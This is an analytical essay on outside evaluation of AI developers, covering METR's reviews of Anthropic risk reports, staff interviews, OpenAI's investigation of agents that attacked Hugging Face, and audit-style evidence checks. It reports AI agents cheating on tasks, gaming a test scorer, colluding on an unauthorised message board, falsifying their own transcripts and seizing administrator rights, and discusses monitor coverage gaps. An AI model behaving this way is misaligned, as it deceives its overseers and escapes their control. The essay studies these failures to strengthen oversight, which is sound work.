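METR's second review covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the risk report on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report in response and sent the new version on 3 March. METR (2026) published a separate review of each version and recommends reading the first.

The pilot shows why. An early draft of that review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. The fixes improved the risk report, but they also meant that the public saw a corrected argument and a milder review, and learned less about how well Anthropic judges risk without help. The evaluator also becomes something of a co-author, which can make it harder to judge the report impartially.

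With two versions, readers can see what changed. The later review of the Opus 4.6 report drops two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, though they could plausibly arise in other stages of training.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, METR disagrees with Anthropic on two main points. The first is about the alignment assessment, the set of tests and investigations in which Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. METR thought the model could often recognise artificial scenarios, so its good behaviour in them wasn't very informative unless Anthropic also studied how often the model recognised them and how that affected its behaviour.

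METR had its own reasons for doubt. While measuring what the models could do, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although it used different methods to catch cheating in the two models. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. The assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, and METR thought it plausible that the assessment had missed other things. METR said it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It at least mostly agreed with every other claim in the report.

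The second disagreement was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Its main evidence was a staff survey. Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. But according to the system card, three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers to no after Anthropic followed up with them.

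They may have misunderstood the question the first time. They may also have felt pressure when their employer followed up only with the people who had said yes. METR raised the possibility of pressure but said it was very uncertain how much it mattered, because Anthropic hadn't described the follow-up in detail.

### Answers that only the evaluator sees

Anthropic resolved several of METR's objections in private messages. For instance, METR thought the report gave too little information about Anthropic's use of AI to scan its reinforcement learning environments for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic then told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

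In another exchange, Anthropic said that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems, so the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Both changes seem right, and someone who had read only the risk report would have had no reason to make them.

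METR labelled the issues it had dropped or downgraded for private reasons, so readers at least know where this happened. It also assessed the report's five redactions and found that publishing the hidden passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. However, it did not review whether Anthropic should have included the private answers in the report. Comparing the public and private texts can't reveal information that was left out of both.

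METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't exist yet when a company has to decide whether to release a model.

### A conclusion without enough evidence

In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that covers automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this claim.

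Most of METR's objections were about a staff survey, apparently the same one. They were as follows:

- **The sample was small.** METR doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but it's easy to do for 16 people. Even if they were a random sample of staff, a result of zero would be compatible (at the usual 95% confidence level) with about one in six employees thinking otherwise.
- **The answer options were too coarse.** On a yes-or-no question, for example, someone who sees a 40% chance and someone who sees a 1% chance may both answer "no".
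- **The framing was poor.** METR recommended that Anthropic change how it put the questions.
- **People answer such questions badly.** Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.
- **Anthropic miscounted.** One participant hadn't answered one of the questions, and Anthropic's summary counted the missing answer as a "no".

The miscount is small and changes little by itself, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and a reader with only the summary could not have noticed it.

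METR also objected to the argument as a whole because Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. AI might greatly speed up AI research before that point, and this could be dangerous too. A model that can't replace a single researcher could still double each researcher's output. Even a large survey about replacing researchers wouldn't show whether a model could do this.

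As in March, METR published a second version that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still contains the objections about acceleration and calibration, so the planned revisions evidently didn't resolve them.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion, though it said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It had since run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. For later models, the company's failure to support its conclusion with enough evidence is arguably more important than whether its conclusion was right, because the same reasoning about a more capable model could lead it to underestimate the risk.

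### The public report and the private one

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed two parts of it with very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither.

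For the part on automated research, METR had the private report and a large amount of internal data, which it had obtained for a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The public version of that study leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic assessed how close it had come to one of its own thresholds, which *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*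 (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a value of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

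The public sentence was accurate about the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. An evaluator asked only to verify it could have passed it. But most readers would take "not yet" to mean that the company was still some way below 2, when it privately thought it might already have reached it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

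METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had as of 15 July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version of the report, without which METR could not have made the comparison. But the review came out on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the public report. Soon afterwards, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had now crossed the threshold, a judgement that Rodriguez notes was based partly on what the company expected from future models.

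Biologists can use the same method. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which covers the chemical and biological risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, cites SecureBio's review of an earlier risk report as an example of how this could work. The assessor gets all the nonpublic data behind the company's decision, asks follow-up questions, and publishes a conclusion about the risk. The reviewers wanted an outside assessment at least this thorough because Anthropic's case for the model relied largely on subjective evidence and the company had disclosed no such assessment.

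### Records never written, or never handed over

Document reviews work poorly when the company doesn't know about a problem. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons misuse had not covered conversations by some of its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations at about 133 million. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company took eleven months to notice the gap, and that its rating for that category of risk got worse in retrospect.

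During those months, an evaluator who asked for every document about the filters would have found nothing about the gap, because nobody had written about it. Only the raw transcripts could reveal it. Anthropic eventually had one of its models search everything people had typed in the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic admitted that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

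The same problem affects any statement that a company has found no incidents. In the pilot review, METR told Anthropic that such statements would be more convincing if the company put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and shared them with reviewers. A few months later, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, covered about 10% of use, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. If an agent misbehaved in the other 90%, there would probably be no record unless a person noticed.

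Sometimes a record exists but the company withholds it. During the work in autumn 2026, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases because it considered the material too sensitive, according to a METR passage that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR knew about these refusals and could tell readers. A document unknown to the evaluator is a bigger problem, since the evaluator can't request it or report that it's missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

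METR's checklist includes an item meant to replace this presumption with a statement from Anthropic that it has shared everything essential. The statement is worth requesting because an employee who reads a false answer can contradict it, and a company would find a written falsehood harder to explain later than silence. But the item covers only information the company knows about, and other items cover only whether there is any "known reason" to doubt the model's behaviour, so Anthropic could have answered all of them honestly while the contractor conversations went unfiltered.

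## Interviewing staff and working inside the company

Evaluators can learn things from staff that company documents leave out. For example, a company may require engineers to investigate every alert from the system that monitors its AI agents, while night-shift engineers routinely dismiss one common type of alert without reading it. No document would mention this habit, but a new engineer would probably hear about it in the first week. Staff may also know who argued against a release before the company settled on the confident wording in its risk report.

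Employees can also tell an evaluator where to look, for example by mentioning a document and the team that has it. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Interview answers are weaker evidence than good records. People forget things and guess about other teams' work. An employee who owns shares in the company has a reason to make it look good, and one who has just lost an argument with a manager may have a reason to make it look bad. So an evaluator should treat most answers as leads to check.

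### How to run the interviews

The choice of interviewees probably matters most. Suppose 10 of the 100 people who work on a model have a serious concern about it. If the evaluator picks 12 of the 100 at random, the chance of interviewing at least one of the 10 is about three in four. If the company picks the 12, the chance could be zero, and the evaluator couldn't tell this from the answers.

A sensible evaluator would start with the people whose jobs matter to the question, such as whoever was on call during an incident, and add a few names at random. A few people usually know the most about any given subject, and a purely random sample could miss them. The evaluator would also ask each person who else it should talk to and who would disagree with their account. To do this, it needs a staff directory and the freedom to interview the people named.

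People are less candid when their manager is in the room, even if they like the manager. A company lawyer probably has the same effect. The company may have a fair reason to send someone, since an engineer may not know which details are secret, but it can instead brief the engineer beforehand and check the draft report for secrets afterwards. Leaving names out of the report also helps people speak freely, though not much if only two people knew about the problem.

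The evaluator should put the same question to several people, separately, and before they have had much chance to compare answers. Their answers may differ without anyone lying, because the head of a monitoring team may describe the procedure while an engineer describes what happened on a particular day. Agreement can also mislead. If five engineers all heard in the same meeting that training had put no pressure on a model's chain of thought, their five answers provide about as much evidence as one. METR was trying to avoid this problem in 2025 when it asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's written answers.

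The evaluator should look for a record to check each important answer against. This is easier if the questions are about particular events. An engineer who is asked whether the team reads its alerts will probably say yes. If the evaluator instead asks which alert the engineer read most recently and what happened next, it can look up that alert. If there is no record, the evaluator can still report the answer, as long as it makes clear that the only evidence is what someone said.

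### What staff may tell the evaluators

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues, so an employee who mentions a problem to METR in casual conversation is doing what the company asked. The encouragement doesn't oblige anyone to talk, though, and outsiders can't yet tell how freely employees do.

OpenAI's rules for Apollo Research are much stricter. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to the same NPR report on Boise State Public Radio. This makes it hard for an employee to raise a concern quietly, because the company will probably find out who is asking to talk.

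Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this in writing, or it could look for a two-week gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't get the logs, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant to the claim about monitoring, but it presumably can't tell them that the monitor was off.

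This rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report and pushes the evaluator to find a record, which evaluators should do anyway. An attestation is also better evidence than an anonymous remark, since the company can't easily disown it later. Employees may speak more freely if they know the evaluator won't publish a remark without other evidence.

The rule works worst for the kind of information that makes interviews worth doing. If engineers have an unwritten habit of ignoring certain alerts, there may be no record for Apollo to find, and then OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo can also try to prove the habit independently, but that depends partly on OpenAI, which decides what data Apollo can see.

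OpenAI says it developed its protocols with input from the evaluators, and that the protocols balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the independence of the assessments. It told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that evaluators have a process for getting statements from the company about things they have learned informally. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by ITPro, that it lets evaluators talk to its researchers and engineers because evaluators need evidence and context to find failures the company may not have anticipated.

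The company may also have legal reasons for caution. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in the same week as it announced the agreements, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". When a company is being sued, its lawyers would normally want to know what its staff are telling outsiders. The restrictions may therefore be tightest after a serious incident, when the public most needs an outside account.

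Critics object mainly to how much control OpenAI keeps. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn, wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". According to thezvi, all three argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

Von Arx complains that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack. The attestation rule makes that access more important, because Apollo needs independent proof to publish what an employee has said, and Slack messages could provide it. Full access would expose a lot of private and irrelevant conversation, but OpenAI could let evaluators search only the channels about a particular model or incident.

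### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation is probably the best-documented case of outsiders working inside an AI developer. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was contracting with METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods, including much of what went wrong. METR took no fee, though the team used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

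The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but the team found that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were mainly looking for ways to fool the test's automated scorer.

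On 29 July OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. It also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem, so the team examined very little of the company's own conduct.

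### How two days became six

OpenAI had planned a single visit of about two days. The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. It asked for more and got about 200, along with all 1.2 million message board entries, which arrived late on the last day. The team wrote part of its draft in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI sent it to the members' outside accounts the next morning. In that draft, the team said it couldn't draw confident conclusions because it didn't know how complete the data was.

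On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data. The team offered to go ahead without the data if it could describe the gap in its report, and OpenAI accepted because assembling everything would have taken substantial extra time. OpenAI also invited the team back for 5 and 6 August to ask how the existing data had been put together.

During this second visit, the team estimated how much of the relevant activity its transcripts covered. It took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. So the transcripts probably covered well under half of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the team back again.

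During the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones. It had selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team repeated its test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and at least a likely source for six more.

I expect most evaluators to face some version of this problem, since a company under pressure will hand over whatever it can assemble quickly. The team handled it well by asking how OpenAI had chosen the data and then checking the transcripts against a different source. OpenAI also deserves credit for confirming an unwelcome result and acting on it.

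The extra days changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. It found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out others that were harder to spot. Until that visit, it had also thought the name of an important agent referred to a phase of a project. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have got a much less accurate report, or at least a much vaguer one.

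### What the staff contributed

The team asked to speak to researchers investigating the incident and spoke to nine of them in some depth, which helped it understand where the data came from. The team and an OpenAI researcher also looked through the 18.8 million entries in the same storage area that were not in the team's dataset, and confirmed that these didn't look like deliberate messages.

Another researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, and an evaluator could easily miss such a lead in 1,300 transcripts. But the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so the team could only report the remark.

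METR published that remark without naming the researcher. In August, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information, so it could have removed the remark and evidently didn't. Under the terms Apollo accepted in November, the remark would have stayed out unless OpenAI had formally attested to it or Apollo had established it independently. OpenAI had the final say in both cases, but in November it could keep a remark out by declining to confirm it, without having to redact anything.

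### Leaving the reading to AI agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so three people couldn't have read them in six days or even in six months. The team used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, classify the findings and write them up. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team didn't have time to read all of it.

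The analysis was often poor. While preparing one early figure, an agent missed a large amount of data, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception did not find the falsified transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

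GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and made up roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The team found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given malicious work an innocent description, and the agent analysing the case didn't explicitly say that the description was deceptive. METR said it couldn't rule out deliberate deception by its analysis agents, though it saw no specific case of it.

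Using a model so similar to the one under investigation to read the evidence is obviously not ideal. A model from another developer might have missed different things, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts, and any current model would probably have made some of the same mistakes. The team thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also thought the investigation couldn't have been done in the time available without AI, which seems right. The main figures look fairly reliable, because the team checked several of them in more than one way. I'd be more cautious about the anecdotes and the account of how sophisticated the agents' teamwork was.

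### Four rounds of feedback

The team submitted six versions of its report between 1 and 21 August. OpenAI gave four rounds of feedback, most of which included redactions, and the last came two days before publication. Its requests went beyond secrets and factual errors. METR says that in response it made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

Some of the redactions are visible. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others and marked them as such. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the text notes.

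The edits to emphasis and tone are harder to judge, because readers can't see the earlier versions. Some may have made the report fairer, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than the team did, and a first draft written in two days could well have stressed the wrong things. But a company can make a report sound much less alarming without changing any facts. METR had published two versions of its Opus 4.6 review earlier in the year so that readers could compare them. The drafts of this report contained too much confidential material to publish, but a short list of the changes in emphasis might have been possible.

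METR comes close to addressing this in a footnote. It says that it relies on good relationships with companies and doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. It was also aware that its report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in next time. METR writes that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

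METR deserves credit for admitting this, since readers couldn't have worked it out for themselves. The report's numbers are probably unaffected, but readers have reason to suspect that the team sometimes chose milder wording where it could have been harsher.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, about five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

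OpenAI accused three safety researchers it fired of mishandling confidential information, including passing material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The company did not publicly identify the information or the organisation. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries a 9 October statement in which OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in public. The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

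The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers' published letter, as described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

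Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain a company's systems to an evaluator could break a confidentiality rule in the process, especially if the people involved understand the rule differently. OpenAI has given too few specifics for outsiders to tell whether this happened. It says it keeps individual employment matters private, which is a normal policy and often protects the employee, but here the former employees were the ones asking for details.

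The effect on other staff is much the same whichever account is right. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how to avoid it, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". An evaluator might never detect this, since an interviewee who is holding back can look much like one who has nothing to report.

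OpenAI's list of approved employees might help the people on it, because they at least have the company's permission to talk. But they may still not know what they're allowed to say. Clear written rules on that, together with a promise not to punish honest mistakes, would probably improve interviews more than a longer list of names. OpenAI did say in its statement that it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

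Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, although the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

### Knowing the people you evaluate

People who evaluate AI developers and people who work on safety inside them belong to a small field. They often know each other's work and sometimes write papers together. This helps, because an evaluator who understands how a training run works can ask better questions, and an engineer is more likely to be frank with someone whose judgement they respect. The Hugging Face team could hardly have done its work without OpenAI's researchers, and thanked them for being forthcoming and for making time during an unusually busy period.

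It's also harder to criticise people who have stayed late to find data for you. An evaluator may scrutinise a friendly researcher's explanation less than the same explanation from a stranger. Evaluators and staff who share a professional background may also share assumptions that neither side thinks to question, such as which risks are worth worrying about. All of this can happen without anyone being dishonest, which is partly why it is hard to notice.

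Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI shows how closely evaluators and developers can be connected. Apollo says the pilot builds on earlier joint work in which the two tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert oversight, so it may partly be judging methods it has already worked on. But the joint work has also produced unflattering results. One project showed that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users tell them to do.

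The wish to be invited back can affect an evaluator even with no fee at stake, as METR's footnote shows. METR worried about its own future access, but also that the public would lose a source of information if companies stopped inviting outsiders in after incidents. This concern is reasonable, but it pushes the evaluator towards mildness just as a wish for repeat business would. It may be even harder to resist, because the evaluator can tell itself that it is being gentle for the public's sake.

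Evaluators who depend on a developer sometimes still criticise it publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that early in the pilot, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo still had months of work inside the company ahead of it. But complaining about access is probably easier than criticising the work of people you sit beside, and Apollo hasn't had to publish its findings yet.

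An evaluator can partly reduce these effects by giving the draft to a colleague who has never worked at the company and has no plans to. That colleague can compare the wording with the evidence and ask why a passage is so mild. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded evaluators also cover disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which presumably limit how soon someone can move between the evaluator and the company. Neither measure does much to reduce the kind of pressure METR described, because a colleague at the same organisation has the same reasons to want to be invited back.

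## Checking what the developer says

By this stage an evaluator has documents, written answers and remarks from staff, nearly all of them from the company it is evaluating. How much the evaluator should trust this evidence depends largely on how easily the company could have shaped it.

Suppose a developer claims that a monitoring system watches everything its AI agents do on the company's own servers. An evaluator could have any of five kinds of evidence for this. They run from the easiest for the developer to shape to the hardest:

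1. An unsupported statement. The head of the monitoring team says in a meeting that the system covers everything.
2. A formal attestation. The company puts the claim in writing and someone signs it.
3. A document the company chose. It sends the evaluator last quarter's internal report on the monitoring.
4. A record the evaluator drew. The evaluator picks agent sessions at random from the servers' records and looks for each one in the monitor's log.
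5. The evaluator's own test. It has an agent do something forbidden on the servers and waits for an alert.

A signed attestation is better evidence than the same statement made in a meeting, because the signer has a reason to check it first. A document the company wrote before the evaluator asked is better still. To influence a randomly drawn record or the evaluator's own test, the developer would usually have to falsify something or rig a system, which is harder and riskier than wording a statement favorably.

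Financial auditors use a similar ranking. *ISA (UK) 500* (2020) is the UK version of the international standard on audit evidence, published by the country's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. Under this standard, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the company or if the auditor obtains it directly. Written evidence is also generally more reliable than spoken evidence, so notes taken during a meeting are better evidence than someone's later spoken account of it.

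Under the standard, inquiry, the auditors' term for asking people questions, is also ordinarily not enough on its own to show that a company's accounts are free of material misstatements or that its controls work. *AS 1105*, the equivalent standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, has much the same rule. Under the White House accord, outside evaluators are to assess whether a company's controls operate as intended, which a financial auditor couldn't determine from interviews alone.

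Inquiry can still reveal that something is wrong. If an engineer says the monitor was off for two weeks in August, that is strong evidence, because few people would invent such a fault in their own system. A claim that the monitor was never off is weaker evidence, since the engineer might say so even if it were false. Under the British standard, an auditor can also treat management's refusal to make a requested statement as evidence.

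The FRC warns that the ranking has important exceptions. An evaluator's own test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test, or if staff answer alerts faster because they know evaluators are in the building. Collecting more evidence doesn't make up for its poor quality.

METR's autumn study of Anthropic shows how much findings can depend on the kind of evidence. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Benchmark scores showed the company's models improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

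These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The benchmark figure also depends on the developer, because it uses Anthropic's own version of a public index. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased models, so an outsider with access only to the released models would have missed part of the speed-up.

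### Four claims, from easy to hard

Developers make many kinds of claims about safety, and an evaluator can check some much more thoroughly than others.

| Claim | How an evaluator could check it | What it would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 40% on a test | Run the test again | That it has the same model the company uses, and that nobody trained the model to underperform |
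| A safeguard covers all internal use | Compare a separate list of internal use with the safeguard's log | That the list is complete |
| A safety concern changed a decision | Compare plans and messages from before and after someone raised the concern | That the reasons people wrote down were the real ones |
| No other incident occurred | Search the records for incidents | That the records are complete and unaltered, and that the search would recognise an incident |

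Test scores are the easiest of the developer's claims to check. Brundage and colleagues expect evaluators with moderately deep access to rerun a sample of the developer's tests. They also suggest taking statistical signatures of a model to confirm that the version the evaluator tested is the one in use.

An evaluator who checks a safeguard's coverage using only the safeguard's own records can miss the gaps. For example, if an evaluator takes 300 entries from a monitor's log and checks that the monitor scanned each session, all 300 will pass, because a session that the monitor missed wouldn't be in the log. Auditors call this issue "direction of testing". To find out whether a company has understated its debts, an auditor looks at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments instead of the recorded debts, because any of these could reveal a debt missing from the accounts.

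At an AI developer, an evaluator can do the equivalent by taking a record that the monitoring team doesn't produce, such as the list of jobs that ran on the servers, and looking for each job in the monitor's log. Anthropic's filters missed some contractors' conversations for eleven months. An evaluator who sampled the filters' own log during that time would have found nothing wrong, however large the sample.

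When a developer says that a safety concern changed a decision, an evaluator has to check whether the concern caused the change. A developer might delay a release because a researcher objected, because the servers weren't ready, or for both reasons. The best evidence is probably dated records: the original plan, the objection, and a new plan that gives the objection as the reason. An evaluator who is present when the developer makes the decision doesn't have to reconstruct it later. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of live review at their higher levels of assurance.

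The evaluator can also look at the company's habits. When auditors assess what managers say they intend to do, they may consider whether those managers have done what they said in the past. Similarly, an evaluator could count the safety objections that staff raised over a year and how many of them changed anything. One delayed release sounds reassuring, but less so if it was the only result of 30 objections. (Some of the 30 may of course have been mistaken.)

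### Claims that something didn't happen

Claims that something did not happen are the hardest to check. An evaluator can show that an incident occurred with one good record, but ruling one out requires all the relevant records and a search that would have found the incident in them.

A company's report that it found no incidents tells an evaluator little if the company was unlikely to notice one. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent seriously misbehaved last year. If the company would have noticed such an incident 90% of the time, its honest report of finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 9%. If it would have noticed only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. The company would give the same answer in both cases, so the evaluator needs to ask how the company looks for incidents as well as whether it found any.

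The Hugging Face investigation did not address whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, because the agreement excluded that question. According to The Decoder, METR has said that to study such questions thoroughly, outsiders would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents.

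The team that worked at OpenAI in August had only part of this. It had transcripts and interviews, but it couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The team also had to request data from OpenAI's systems rather than retrieve it directly, as METR reported.

AI evaluators also have to consider that the model may alter the records, a problem financial auditors don't usually face. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team saw no sign of redaction. But that attestation covered only what OpenAI had done, and some of the agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

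The message board could have had the same problem. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that hosted it, and OpenAI copied it the next day. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted anything important, because it had seen no successful attempt and they had little reason to try, but it couldn't rule out that they had.

An evaluator can test some claims that a developer did not do something by checking whether a total adds up. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which means tracking what a company uses its computing power for. If a developer can account for 97% of its computing power, a secret training run is still possible, but it can have used no more than the other 3%. They say the accounting is technically difficult, and that evaluators at lower levels of assurance will probably have to take claims about computing power on trust. METR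 had to do that in its 2025 review.

### How many records to read

Suppose 1% of a developer's agent sessions contain a problem, and an evaluator draws 100 sessions at random. Each session has a 99% chance of being fine, so the chance that the sample contains no problems is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

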